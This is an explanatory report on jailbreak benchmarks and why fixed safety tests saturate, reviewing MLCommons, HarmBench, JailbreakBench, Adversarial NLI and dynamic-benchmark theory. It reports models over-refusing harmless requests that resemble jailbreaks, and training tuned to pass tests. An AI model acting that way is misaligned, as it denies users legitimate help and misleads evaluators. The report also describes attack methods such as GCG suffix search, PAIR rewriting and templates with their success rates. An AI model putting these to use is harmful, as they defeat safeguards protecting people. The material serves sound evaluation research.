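# Do continuously refreshed jailbreak and safety benchmarks avoid the saturation of fixed ones?

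## Why do fixed safety tests stop being informative, and what would count as avoiding that?

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to give harmful help its safeguards are meant to prevent. Companies train chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude to refuse requests for help with things like weapons or fraud, and many add filters that screen inputs and outputs. People get past these defences with role-play, disguised wording and strings of text that a search program has found. Jailbreak benchmarks measure how often these attempts work. Developers report the scores when they release a model, researchers use them to compare defences, and some buyers and regulators treat them as evidence that a system is safe to use.

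Most of these benchmarks are static, meaning that everybody runs the same prompts, which don't change after publication. Static tests are inexpensive and make comparison easy, but they stop being informative over time. A refreshed benchmark gets new prompts, attacks or attackers, either on a schedule or for each model. It can still stop being informative after a refresh, and two versions of it may not measure the same thing.

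### One run, from goal to score

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark with typical parts, published by MLCommons, an industry consortium that tests AI systems. It starts from 264 seed goals, which are harmful requests in plain words, with 24 for each of eleven hazards such as violent crime, privacy violations and indiscriminate weapons. The testers first send each seed to the model unchanged to get a baseline. They then apply an attack, which turns the seed into an attack prompt by putting the same request inside, for example, a fictional role or an odd format. The model responds, and a judge (a person or, more often, another language model) decides whether the response counts as harmful. MLCommons uses several language models as judges and calibrates them against human ratings. The judges still tended to mark safe responses as unsafe,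 so some of any score is judge error.

Results are usually summarized as the attack success rate (ASR), which is the share of either attack attempts or harmful goals for which the judge finds that the model gave harmful help. These two rates can differ widely. If an attacker makes ten attempts on each of 100 goals and succeeds exactly once per goal, the ASR is 10% by attempt and 100% by goal.

Across eight models that anyone can download, Maple and colleagues found unsafe responses to 11.08% of plain requests (seeds) and 18.65% of attack prompts. The resilience gap, which is the safe-response rate on plain requests minus the rate on the same requests under attack, was therefore 7.57 percentage points. This gap is useful alongside the attack success rate (ASR) because a model can do badly under attack simply by responding unsafely to plain requests too.

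### How a fixed test wears out

Contamination is the presence of test prompts, or close copies, in a model's training data. It can happen without cheating, because a published list of harmful requests is natural material for safety training, and web crawls pick up other copies. A contaminated model should score markedly better on the published prompts, which it has learned to refuse, than on new prompts of the same kind and difficulty.

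Developers can also tune a model to a test without training on any of its prompts, by running the test after each round of training and keeping the changes that improve the score. Hiding the prompts does little to prevent this, because developers know roughly what the test looks like. One symptom is a model that refuses harmless requests because they resemble the test. Maple and colleagues describe how a developer might train a system to reject anything that looks like a jailbreak, even if the content is harmless. Such a system could look safer under attack than on plain requests. Three of the larger models in the MLCommons run did show this pattern, called a negative resilience gap. However, the cause can't be determined from the gap alone, and Maple and colleagues also list real robustness, failure to understand the transformed prompts, and quirks of the judges or of text generation as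 possibilities.

A fixed test can also stop being informative because defenders patch the techniques they know about and attackers find others, while the benchmark keeps measuring resistance to the old ones. If this is happening, attack success rates should fall on the old attacks for most well-defended models at about the same time, and stay high on newer ones. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) shows the first half of this pattern. On a test that inserts known jailbreaks into harmful requests, the reasoning version of GPT-5 gave safe responses at rates between 0.995 and 0.999 across four kinds of harm, compared with 0.937 to 0.981 for the older GPT-4o. This is good evidence that GPT-5 resists those jailbreaks, but it doesn't show much about how the model would handle new ones.

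The three causes overlap in practice. A model trained on last year's attack prompts has contaminated training data, fits the style of the test, and may well be robust to those attacks.

### Two ends of the scale

A test is saturated when scores are so close to one end of the scale that it no longer separates models. Mathematics tests nearly always saturate at the top, but a safety test can saturate at either end, when almost every model has an attack success rate (ASR) near 0% or almost every model has one near 100%.

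Models now get near-perfect safety scores on developers' own tests of plain harmful requests. In OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024), four models score between 0.99 and 1 on the standard refusal test. By August 2025 OpenAI had concluded that this set "no longer provides a useful signal" of incremental change and planned to stop publishing it. OpenAI replaced it with longer conversations that resemble real traffic. In the system card for GPT-5.5 Instant, it still reported results on the new set and explained that it had built the set around cases its existing models did not yet handle well. This leaves some room for scores to improve, but a developer that selects cases its own models fail will get low scores partly because of that selection, so the scores should not be read as failure rates in ordinary use.

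Making prompts harder does not always fix saturation. Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) that its one-message safety tests had saturated, with the model giving harmless responses to 99.64% of requests that broke the rules. The company then generated 5,000 such requests for each of 14 policy areas, a larger set than before, and rewrote them to make the harmful intent less explicit. Opus 4.6 scored 99.18% and the previous model, Opus 4.5, scored 99.28%. With that many prompts, the difference of a tenth of a point was statistically significant, but Anthropic's staff also compared the two models' responses and saw no meaningful difference in safety. A big enough test will separate almost any two models, even when the difference is too small to be useful.

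In the same exercise, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 8.50% of harmless requests with elaborate justifications, while the newest model, Opus 4.6, refused 0.04%. The harder set did separate the models, but Opus 4.6 was already near the best possible score. Anthropic kept the old, saturated tests anyway because they can still show when a new model has got worse.

One table in *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), by Naphade and colleagues, shows scores bunched at both ends of the scale. The benchmark draws its categories of harm from government and company policies and scores safety from 0 to 1. Of the 14 models, 13 score 0.94 or more on prompts about sowing social division, and nine score 0.05 or less on automated decision-making. Neither category does much to separate the models bunched together, although overall scores are spread widely, from 0.17 to 0.89 for the twelve models that answered.

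The other two, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, have perfect scores in the table because moderation filters in the companies' APIs blocked every prompt before it reached the model. That is a success for someone who uses the filtered product and faces these prompts. But the scores don't show how the models behave without the filter, or which attacks the filter would miss.

An attack success rate (ASR) near zero can mean either that the test has saturated or that the model is robust. The score alone isn't enough to distinguish these cases, because they differ in how the model would respond to attacks that the test does not contain. Results are also ambiguous, though less so, when every model fails. Safeguards may be weak everywhere, or the judge may be applying a policy that the developers never trained their models to follow.

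Averaging scores across datasets makes saturation harder to see. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) audited HELM Safety, a leaderboard that reports one mean over five datasets. Four of the five plausibly measure whether a model refuses harmful requests. On three of those four, the mean pass rate across the leaderboard's models was between 0.92 and 0.94. Only HarmBench, a 2024 jailbreak benchmark, still had much variation, with a pass rate of 0.67. Most of the movement in the refusal part of the overall score therefore comes from one dataset, which a reader of the leaderboard would not know. Stewart and colleagues note that a dataset that is saturated for these models may still be informative for weaker ones.

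### How good is the evidence that fixed tests age?

Developers' scores show that tests are saturating, but not why. The most direct comparison of old and new prompts concerns guardrails, the separate classifiers that screen requests to a chatbot. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten publicly available guardrails on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 of Young's own new prompts. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, the best of the ten overall, classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. The smallest reported drop, for one of IBM's guardrails, was 6.5 percentage points.

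Part of this is an artefact of the different mix of prompts. About 38% of the public prompts are harmless requests, against 7% of the new ones, and a permissive guardrail scores well on harmless requests because it lets nearly everything through. Recalculating from Young's tables for harmful prompts alone shrinks the 26-point drop of Meta's LlamaGuard-3-8B to about 3 points. It missed nearly four-fifths of the harmful prompts in both sets. Qwen3Guard's accuracy on harmful prompts still falls from about 91% to about 30%. The new set is small, but its margin of error of about 8 points is much smaller than this fall.

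The cause of the fall is unclear, because the new prompts also differ in style. They put their requests in plausible professional settings, while many of the public ones are blunt, or are jailbreaks that circulated in 2022 and 2023. The new prompts could therefore be harder even for a guardrail that was never trained on a public benchmark. Young concedes that the study cannot prove contamination, and that the change in style could explain the gap. Isolating the effect of contamination would require new prompts that match the old ones in style and difficulty. The study is strong evidence that a high score on public prompts need not carry over to different attacks, but weak evidence about memorisation.

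*Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) treats ageing as a risk that benchmark design can reduce. Its BenchRisk project lists 57 ways a benchmark can mislead its users and 196 measures against them. Each failure starts with a severity between 0 and 1 and a likelihood of 1, and a benchmark earns points for measures that lower either. For example, developers who can run a test as often as they like can tune their models to it, a failure with severity 0.8. MLCommons's AILuminate benchmark earns 0.56 points for restricting on-demand runs, which the assessors estimate cuts the likelihood by 70%. One of BenchRisk's five scales is longevity, which runs from 0 (no risk mitigated) to 100.

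Of 26 benchmarks, 20 score 11 or less on longevity, including six that score zero. AnthropicRedTeam, one of the three datasets that Stewart and colleagues found saturated, scores 5. AILuminate stands out at 75, as does the private version of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, at 52. McGregor and colleagues blame the low scores more on academic incentives than on bad design, since conferences reward researchers for publishing their data.

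These are expert estimates of risk, though, not observed lifetimes. When five of the project's members separately scored one benchmark, their agreement was moderate (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.53, where 1 is perfect). At least one BenchRisk author also worked on AILuminate. McGregor and colleagues compared longevity scores with how quickly models had overtaken seven benchmarks, but judged the sample far too small for a conclusion.

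For observed saturation there is Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, who studied 60 text benchmarks, mostly tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding. They call a benchmark saturated when its leading models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the best score that seems achievable. If the leaders bunch together well below that level, they call it stagnation. Their index takes the best score $s_1$ and the fifth-best $s_5$, divides the difference by its standard error (the size of gap that chance alone would tend to produce), and converts the result to a number between 0 and 1:

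$$S = e^{-R^2}, \qquad R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{SE}$$

An S near 1 means the top five models' scores differ by less than noise. Akhtar and colleagues count an S of 0.7 or higher as high saturation, and 29 of the 60 benchmarks reach it.

That count depends heavily on how the formula handles test size. To stop huge test sets from dominating, it treats a test of n items as if it had only √n. If the leader scores 99% and the fifth model 97% on a 400-prompt test, the index is about 0.81 (high saturation) using √400, or 20, items, but about 0.02 (low saturation) using all 400. Akhtar and colleagues report that only 18% of benchmarks stay in the same band under the full count, although the ranking of benchmarks hardly changes. The formula must also explain some of their finding that larger tests saturate less, since a larger n directly shrinks the noise term.

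Saturation was only weakly related to a benchmark's age. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were already saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, and the trend was not statistically significant.

Keeping the test data private made no measurable difference in this study, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to show whether privacy works. BenchRisk gives higher longevity scores to benchmarks that keep their data private, but it assumes the benefit and does not measure it. Secrecy probably prevents direct training on the prompts but not tuning or new attacks. Akhtar and colleagues also recommend periodic refreshes, but they did not test whether refreshing helps, and they point out that saturation sometimes means a task has been solved.

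### What can change, and how to judge the result

The makers of a safety benchmark can renew four things:

- The prompts. *AIR-BENCH Live* rewrites its old prompts and generates new ones when new regulations add categories of harm.
- The attack methods. The maintainers add and retire techniques, usually in a numbered release, as MLCommons intends to do.
- The automated attacker that runs on each model. Software searches for a prompt that works on the particular model under test, an approach that HarmBench helped to standardise.
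- The human attackers. People try to fool the current model, in rounds or in open competitions. Dynabench did this for tests of language understanding.

Each way of refreshing a test addresses a different problem. New prompts help against contamination, but if they use old techniques, they don't test a model against newer attacks. New techniques applied to well-known seed goals do test newer attacks, but the goals are still exposed to contamination. An automated attacker that runs a new search on every model is adaptive, because it adjusts its prompts to the target. A stored list contains only transfer attacks, which are prepared on one model and tried unchanged on another. However, the search algorithm is also fixed, so defenders can study it. Human attackers can come up with new ideas, but next year's group may be better or worse at this than last year's.

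Keeping scores away from 0% and 100% is not enough, because anyone can do that by making the test harder until models start failing. A refreshed benchmark has to meet four criteria to count as avoiding saturation.

A refreshed benchmark should keep separating models. Separability is the share of model pairs whose scores the benchmark can distinguish with statistical confidence. Ten models make 45 pairs, so a benchmark that distinguishes 36 of them has a separability of 80%. The differences should also be large enough to matter to someone choosing between the models, because even a gap as small as Anthropic's tenth of a point can be statistically significant.

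It should resist contamination, so that a model does about as well on unseen prompts as on old ones of equal difficulty.

A refreshed benchmark's scores should stay comparable across releases. If one model has an attack success rate of 20% on this year's release and another had 20% on last year's, a reader will assume that they are about equally robust, and the maintainers need some way to check. They could rerun older models on the new release or carry some prompts over from one release to the next. But the carried-over prompts are the most likely to leak, so using them makes the benchmark less resistant to contamination.

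Finally, the benchmark should predict robustness to attackers outside it. Models that resist its attacks should also resist skilled people using their own methods. Of the four criteria, only this one can show whether a 0% ASR reflects real robustness. If every model scores 0%, the benchmark is still valid as long as outside attackers also fail. A wide spread of scores is misleading if those attackers can break every model with equal ease.

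## What happened when language-understanding tests were renewed with adversarial examples?

Language-understanding tests saturated years before jailbreak benchmarks did. GLUE, a 2018 collection of reading tests, saturated within about a year, although its creators had thought it was beyond the methods of the day. One response, called dynamic adversarial data collection, was to pay people to write questions that the best current model got wrong, retrain the model on them, and repeat. Refreshed safety benchmarks follow the same basic pattern. The models in these experiments date from 2018 to 2021 and are far weaker than current ones, so their scores are only of historical interest, but the problems with the method are still relevant.

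### One round, step by step

Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, applied the procedure to natural language inference (NLI). In this task a model reads a passage and a second statement, and decides whether the passage makes the statement definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. One round has four steps:

1. A paid writer receives a passage and a target answer, such as "definitely incorrect". The writer composes a statement for which that answer is right but which the model will misjudge. The model responds immediately, and the writer can try again if it wasn't fooled, up to five times in the first round and ten in later ones.
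2. Two other people check each statement that fooled the model. A third breaks ties, and the researchers discard examples that are still in dispute.
3. The researchers build a test set entirely from checked examples that fooled the model. The training set also includes examples that the model got right.
4. They train a new model on everything collected so far, and this model becomes the target for the next round.

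In one example, the passage explained that melee weapons are for hand-to-hand combat, in contrast to ranged weapons. The writer stated that melee weapons are good for both hand-to-hand and ranged combat, and the model judged this correct.

Each round produces two measurements. The first is any model's score on the stored test set, which becomes a static benchmark when the round ends. The second is how often and how easily people fool the current model, which researchers can measure only while people are still trying to fool it.

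### Three rounds of Adversarial NLI

The first round targeted BERT, a 2018 Google model. Rounds two and three targeted groups of RoBERTa models, Facebook's stronger successor to BERT, and each group had trained on the data from earlier rounds. Verified model errors made up 18.3% of examples in round one, 8.1% in round two and 8.6% in round three. Writers needed an average of 3.4 attempts per passage in the first round and 6.4 in the other two.

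Errors probably rose slightly in round three because the passages changed. The first two rounds used only Wikipedia, while the third added news, fiction and other sources. On Wikipedia passages alone, the error rate fell to 6.9% and the average number of attempts rose to 7.4. Nie and colleagues note that error rates measure model quality fairly only if the writers' skill and the difficulty of the passages stay constant.

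The stored test sets were also hard. This table gives the accuracy of three models on those sets and on MNLI, an ordinary test of the same task, after training on data from all three rounds. Guessing would score about 33%.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 57.4% | 48.3% | 43.5% | 86.0% |
| XLNet | 67.6% | 50.7% | 48.3% | 89.6% |
| RoBERTa | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% | 91.0% |

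Retraining partly fixed each weakness. RoBERTa scored 19.3% on the round-two test before training on that round's data and 44.3% afterwards. But the retrained version scored only 20.4% on round three, because writers had found new ways to fool it.

The stored rounds stayed difficult for a while. GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, scored barely above chance when given a few examples in its prompt. By late 2021, however, the stronger models trained only on ordinary NLI data scored well above chance on round one, as Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) found in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. The largest versions of Microsoft's DeBERTa also did so on rounds two and three, where most other models still scored near chance. Models were therefore starting to improve on the old rounds without having seen any of their training data. Nie and colleagues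 had promised a moving target in place of a static benchmark that would eventually saturate, but keeping the target moving requires someone to pay for each new round.

### Dynabench and the cost of continuing

*Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) describes a website intended to make these rounds routine. People use it to try to fool a live model, and other people check the results. Facebook's AI researchers built the site with several universities, and it launched with four tasks: NLI, question answering, sentiment analysis and hate speech detection.

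Kiela and colleagues object to fixed tests because models soon beat the human score on them and then fail on simple examples of the same skill. They blame accidental patterns in the test data, which let a model answer correctly without the skill the test is supposed to measure. They also argue that worst-case performance matters more than average performance for systems that people will rely on. They propose instead to measure how often people can fool a model while interacting with it.

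Hate-speech detection is the closest of the four tasks to safety testing. In each of four rounds, trained analysts wrote content designed to make a classifier give the wrong answer, and the developers then retrained it. Its error rate fell over the rounds. The final version also scored 94% on HateCheck, a separate set of diagnostic tests, and beat the models that HateCheck's creators had reported. The HateCheck result is better evidence of progress than the falling error rate because the analysts did not write those tests.

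Kiela and colleagues report that each Adversarial NLI example cost about $1.00 to write and check, compared with about $0.50 and $0.64 for two ordinary NLI datasets. Adversarial examples cost more because many attempts fail to fool the model, and each success needs checking. The researchers expected the cost to rise in later rounds as the models got harder to fool, and hoped that the resulting tests would last long enough to justify it.

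They also accept that scores from different rounds aren't directly comparable, and note that machine-translation researchers already accept this in their yearly tests. They recommend evaluating models on every round and on good static tests, perhaps giving recent rounds more weight. They planned for developers to upload their models so that the platform could rescore old models on new data, which would make comparisons possible as long as the old models remained available.

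### What twenty rounds bought

Adversarial NLI had stopped at three rounds, so it was unclear what would happen if the process continued. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, used Dynabench's software to run twenty rounds. To make this feasible, they used only ten passages and asked only whether a statement followed from the passage. They collected 550 examples per round with each of three methods. Some writers worked without a model, some tried to fool a fixed model, and some tried to fool one that was retrained after every round.

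The researchers then trained the same starting model on each collection and tested it on roughly 1,000 statements about the same passages. Experts had written the statements without using a model, so the test was not designed to favour the adversarial data.

Training on ordinary data worked best for the first four rounds. By round twenty, the model trained on adversarial examples from the updated target made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary data. It reached 84.4% accuracy, compared with 93.2% for people. Each adversarial example cost about twice as much as an ordinary one, but Wallace and colleagues judged a few of them better value than many ordinary ones.

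Updating the target had a smaller effect than having a target at all. ALBERT, a different model that nobody had been trying to fool, scored 83.1% after training on ordinary data, 84.6% after training on data from the fixed target and 85.8% after training on data from the updated one. But none of the three collections gave an advantage on outside tests with different passages, so renewal made the model better on these ten passages with no sign that it learned the task more generally.

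During the twenty rounds of data collection, writers fooled the fixed model at a roughly constant rate, but they fooled the updated model less often as the rounds went on. The experiment was about training data, and its results don't show that a renewed test ranks models more accurately or stays useful for longer.

### Why progress can stall after three rounds

Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, asked whether this process can keep improving models indefinitely. They assume a fixed population $\mathcal{D}$ of all the inputs that matter, each with one correct answer, and an initial dataset $\mathcal{D}_0$. In each round $t$:

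1. Developers train a model $h_t$ that is wrong on at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of the current dataset $\mathcal{D}_t$.
2. Annotators find the inputs in $\mathcal{D}$ that $h_t$ gets wrong. Call this collection of errors $\overline{\mathcal{D}}_t$.
3. The organisers mix the initial data with all the error collections so far. In the simplest version, each part has equal weight:

$$\mathcal{D}_{t+1} = \text{mix}(\mathcal{D}_0, \overline{\mathcal{D}}_0, \overline{\mathcal{D}}_1, \ldots, \overline{\mathcal{D}}_t)$$

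At the end, a majority vote of all the models decides the answer to each input. If training were perfect ($\epsilon = 0$), three rounds would be enough to make the majority always correct. Each model would correctly answer every input its predecessors got wrong, so no two models would share an error.

Suppose $\epsilon$ is 1%, the population has 8 million equally common inputs, and the initial data represents it perfectly. The first model is wrong on at most 80,000 inputs. Those errors make up half of the next dataset, and a model that is wrong on 1% of the whole dataset could be wrong on up to 2% of either half. The second model may therefore repeat up to 1,600 of the first model's errors, and may be wrong on up to 160,000 inputs in total.

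The third dataset has three equal parts, so the third model may repeat up to 3% of each earlier model's errors, or 2,400 from the first and 4,800 from the second. The vote fails only where at least two models are wrong, so it fails on at most 1,600 + 2,400 + 4,800 = 8,800 inputs, or 0.11% of the population, compared with 1% for a single model. The general bound is $11\epsilon^2$, plus a term that grows if the initial data is unrepresentative.

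After that, more rounds may achieve very little. Shirali and colleagues construct a case in which every model gets the same 100 of the 8 million inputs wrong. Each model also gets 19,900 others wrong, which differ from model to model. Annotators report all these errors faithfully, but the 100 shared ones are only 0.5% of each collection of 20,000. A model can get all 100 wrong and still be within its 1% allowance, so developers don't have to fix them. Voting doesn't help, because the models all make the same mistake on these inputs.

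This can continue forever because later models can repeat old errors. After 200 rounds in this example, some old error collections make up so little of the mix that a new model can repeat all of an earlier model's errors and still meet the 1% limit. In general, the shared errors make up $\epsilon^2/8$ of the population, and no weighting of the data or the votes guarantees a lower figure.

This is a worst case, and later rounds could still help in practice. To see how often progress stalls, Shirali and colleagues simulated the process 100 times on a set of small photographs and 50 times on NLI data. They kept only examples that a reference model had classified correctly, so zero error was possible. Even so, the error levelled off above zero, and runs that were doing badly tended to keep doing badly. The simulations show that stalling can occur without a contrived example, but they are weak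 evidence of how large models would behave, because the models used were tiny, with at most 120,000 adjustable parameters.

Wrong or arbitrary labels make things worse. Suppose that 5% of the 8 million inputs have random labels. Any model will get about half of these 400,000 "wrong", which makes 200,000 apparent errors, while the first model has at most 80,000 genuine ones. At least 71% of the errors that annotators return then come from random labels. When these errors are mixed equally with the initial data, at least 38% of the next dataset has random labels, up from 5%.

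Shirali and colleagues also found a design with a better guarantee. Organisers run three rounds and combine the three models by majority vote, as before. They then add this combined model's errors to the data and run three more rounds to produce a second combined model. They repeat this once more, and the three combined models vote on the final answer. The error is at most $543\epsilon^3$ if the initial data is representative. If $\epsilon$ is 1%, that is at most 4,344 of the 8 million inputs, about half the earlier bound of 8,800. The worst-case floor also falls, from 100 inputs to 4.

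The complicated design requires nine rounds of training, which organisers must run in sequence because each depends on the errors found before it. Its guarantee also has a large constant, so it improves on the simple design's only when $\epsilon$ is below about 2%. When $\epsilon$ is 5%, its bound is 6.8%, which is worse than the error of a single model.

### How much of this applies to jailbreaks?

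Parts of the theory fit jailbreak testing well. Developers train on attacks that worked, and they can't fix everything. A rare weakness can survive many updates if it makes up only a small share of the training data, and a model can lose its resistance to an old attack as newer ones displace it in that data. This is a good reason to keep testing old attacks after a refresh.

Noisy labels are probably also a problem for jailbreak benchmarks, where a judge's verdict takes the place of the label. If the maintainers keep only the prompts that a judge scored as successful attacks, they will also collect the judge's false alarms, which will make up a growing share of the "successes" as real ones become rarer. Labels were easier to check in NLI because each question had one of three answers, which other people could verify. Dynabench initially avoided tasks where models write free text because it's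 harder to establish whether such a response is wrong, but jailbreak tests have to score free text.

The theory also assumes a fixed population of jailbreaks, but attackers invent new ones and choose whichever works. It assumes that human testers find a model's errors evenly, but they find the ones their own skills and habits lead them to, so coverage is worse than the theory assumes. And its guarantees apply to a majority vote among all the models so far, whereas a company usually releases its latest model, perhaps with some filters.

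The theory also measures success differently, by the share of inputs that go wrong. For a reading test, 100 failures in 8 million would be excellent. But if a chatbot is supposed to refuse to help with weapons, an attacker needs to find only one of those 100 failures and can then use it repeatedly. The theory is therefore most useful as a warning about what repeated patching can miss. It doesn't predict how quickly a refreshed jailbreak benchmark will saturate.

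### Is a test unfair to the model it was built to fool?

Two models can each be wrong on 10% of all inputs without sharing any errors. On a test built from the first model's errors, the first would score 0% and the second 100%, even though they are equally accurate overall.

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, argue that building a test from one model's failures gives developers a reason to build models that are "different without being better". A developer could, for example, avoid the target model's training data so that the new model makes different mistakes. Bowman and Dahl also object that such a test leaves out the skills the target model has already mastered, so it would not reveal that another model lacks them.

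A related worry is that the content of each round may depend on which model was the target. *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (2020) predicts that the people writing the examples will try many kinds of reasoning at first and then settle on those that are hardest for the current target.

The most extensive evidence of unfairness comes from filtering, which makes a test harder with less effort. Phang and colleagues took four existing datasets and used 18 different models, one at a time, to remove the easy questions. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI test, but none scored above 45% after it was filtered with the strongest model. Nearly every model dropped several places in the ranking when it was used as the filter, and none rose. The rankings also varied with the model used as the filter.

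Some of this instability is noise. When every model scores between 35% and 45% and guessing gives 33%, a few questions can change the ranking. Making a saturated test much harder can therefore push scores so close to chance that the test still doesn't separate models reliably. Human annotators had also disagreed more often on the filtered questions, so the comparison rested partly on questions with doubtful answers.

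The evidence is thinner for examples that people write. RoBERTa scored well below chance on rounds two and three of Adversarial NLI, which people wrote to fool it, while most other models scored near chance. Phang and colleagues had only two target models to examine and declined to draw a firm conclusion.

The scores in the Adversarial NLI table also suggest a bias against the target model. RoBERTa beat BERT by 16 points on round one, where BERT was the target, and by 5 points on the ordinary test. On rounds two and three, where RoBERTa was the target, its lead was less than one point. XLNet, which was never a target, beat RoBERTa on both of those rounds, despite scoring lower on round one and on MNLI. XLNet's lead is small enough that chance could explain some of it, and harder questions may narrow the gaps between all the models. But a bias against the target would explain why RoBERTa's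 lead over BERT nearly disappeared.

Defenders of the method can reply that its examples need not be specific to one model. In rounds two and three, Nie and colleagues picked the target at random from several RoBERTa models. These models still did badly on the finished tests, which suggests that the writers had found weaknesses common to RoBERTa models rather than quirks of a single copy. Kiela and colleagues used two models with different designs in Dynabench's fourth NLI round. They recommend including many of the best current designs, but admit that this can't account for future models. In Wallace and colleagues' work with ALBERT, examples aimed at one model were also useful for training another.

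Using several target models should reduce the bias, but Phang and colleagues point out that this takes more resources and doesn't resolve disputed answers. The same issue affects Jailbreak Distillation, a newer method that builds safety tests from attack prompts that succeeded against a chosen group of models.

Bowman and Dahl would prefer better conventional tests, with more reliable labels and either harder questions or many more of them. They estimate that detecting an improvement from 98% to 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many questions as detecting one from 80% to 81%. But they also see a place, alongside conventional tests, for adversarial competitions in which organisers compare how hard it is to find valid examples that fool each of several systems. People try to fool each system specifically, as in open jailbreak competitions, and no single model's errors determine the test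 for the rest.

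## How can a jailbreak benchmark be renewed automatically?

Dynabench relied on people to write new examples in every round. Jailbreak testers can automate much of this work because many published attacks are programs that generate prompts. These programs allow two kinds of renewable benchmark. In the first, testers keep a fixed list of harmful goals and rerun the programs on every new model to generate prompts for that model. In the second, testers run the programs in advance on a few small models, keep the prompts that work best and give every model the same set. Testers build a new set when those prompts stop working.

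### HarmBench: the same goals, new prompts for each model

Before 2024, researchers who published an attack usually devised their own test for it. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) counted at least nine test set-ups in earlier papers, which overlapped too little to show which attack was strongest. Their benchmark, *HarmBench*, gives everyone the same goals, procedure and judge.

Mazeika and colleagues wrote the 510 goals by hand from a summary of four AI companies' usage policies, and removed or changed requests that many people might make for good reasons. The goals include 200 self-contained requests, 100 requests for copyrighted text, 100 that come with a supporting passage and 110 that refer to an image. Those with supporting passages test for help that a search engine couldn't give. One of the researchers searched Google for answers to 20 of these and found none, but found answers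 to half of a sample from AdvBench, an older list of harmful requests. Developers may tune attacks and defences on 100 goals and must keep the other 410 for testing, but this rule relies on trust because the whole list is public.

A test run has three steps:

1. An attack program takes each goal and generates attack prompts for it.
2. The target model responds to each prompt. It always picks the most probable next token (a word or part of a word), which makes the run repeatable, and it stops after 512 tokens.
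3. A judge decides whether each response carries out the goal.

Changing the limit on response length could alter the attack success rate (ASR) by up to 30% under the word-matching judges that earlier papers used.

For most goals, the judge is a version of Llama 2 13B that Mazeika and colleagues trained to classify responses. It counts a response as harmful if it is a clear attempt at the goal, even if it contains mistakes. Otherwise a weak model could look safe just because it was bad at the task.

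The first release covered 18 attack methods from 12 papers. Some search for a prompt that works on the target model, while others prepare prompts on a different model and transfer them. One inserts the request into jailbreaks that people had already written, and another sends the request alone. Only the attacks that search against the target create new prompts for each model, so the rest of the test is much closer to a static benchmark.

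Mazeika and colleagues ran these methods on 33 models, 24 of them downloadable. Every attack had a low success rate on at least one model, and every model did badly against at least one attack, so a benchmark with a single attack could easily have ranked these models misleadingly. Larger models were no more robust than smaller ones from the same family, across sizes from 7 to 70 billion parameters. Robustness differed a lot between families, which suggests that training matters more than size.

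The same work also shows how an attack program can become a less reliable test once models are trained against it. GCG, one of the strongest, searches for a string of text that makes the target more likely to comply. Mazeika and colleagues trained a model against it, using a pool of 180 prompts that GCG kept updating as the model changed. GCG then succeeded on 5.9% of attempts, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B and 30.2% for Llama 2 13B. The trained model also improved against the other attacks, but less so against those that work differently from GCG. A GCG test would therefore overstate the general robustness of a model trained this way, even if every prompt in the test were new.

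### JailbreakBench: any attack, provided the prompts are public

*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) does not standardise attack programs. A good adaptive attack has to suit the defence it targets, so the researchers expected the best programs to vary. Anyone can submit any attack, but they must include the prompts it produced, the model's responses, the judge's verdicts and the number of queries. Others can then check the result, which had often been impossible because papers withheld their prompts.

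Submitters also state their threat model, meaning what the attacker can see and do. The options are a black-box attack, where the attacker sees only the model's responses, a white-box attack, where the attacker can also use the model's internal workings, and a transfer attack. The rules forbid changing the developer's standing instructions to the model or writing the start of its response.

The benchmark has 100 harmful goals in ten categories. 55 of the goals are new, and the rest come from older lists. Each goal has a harmless counterpart on the same topic, and the maintainers flag any defence that refuses more than 90% of these harmless requests. This limit is lenient, since Llama 2 refused more than 60% of them without any added defence and would not be flagged.

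To choose a judge, Chao and colleagues compared six candidates with the majority verdict of three experts on 300 responses. Llama 3 70B agreed with the experts 90.7% of the time. HarmBench's judge agreed 78.3% of the time and marked 26.8% of the acceptable responses as harmful. Submitters are not allowed to use the official judge while developing an attack, because they could produce prompts that the judge counts as successful even though the model gives no real help.

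A public leaderboard lists the results. The paper's own tests, shown here as attack success rates, covered four attacks and four models:

| Attack | Vicuna 13B | Llama 2 7B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular hand-written template | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GCG | 80% | 3% | 47% | 4% |
| PAIR, in which another model rewrites the request | 69% | 0% | 71% | 34% |
| Hand-tuned template plus random search | 89% | 90% | 93% | 78% |

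The template in the first row had been the most popular one on a website for sharing jailbreaks, and Chao and colleagues think OpenAI had probably patched it for that reason. Llama 2's low scores on the first three attacks reflected the limits of those attacks, which had success rates of 0%, 3% and 0%. The fourth attack, which was the newest, worked on 90% of goals. Anyone who had tested the model with only the first three might have concluded that it was robust or that jailbreak tests had saturated.

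GCG's 3% success rate on Llama 2 7B is about a tenth of the 31.8% that Mazeika and colleagues reported for the same attack and model. Chao and colleagues attribute the generally lower GCG scores to harder goals and a stricter judge. Their responses were also shorter, at 150 tokens instead of 512.

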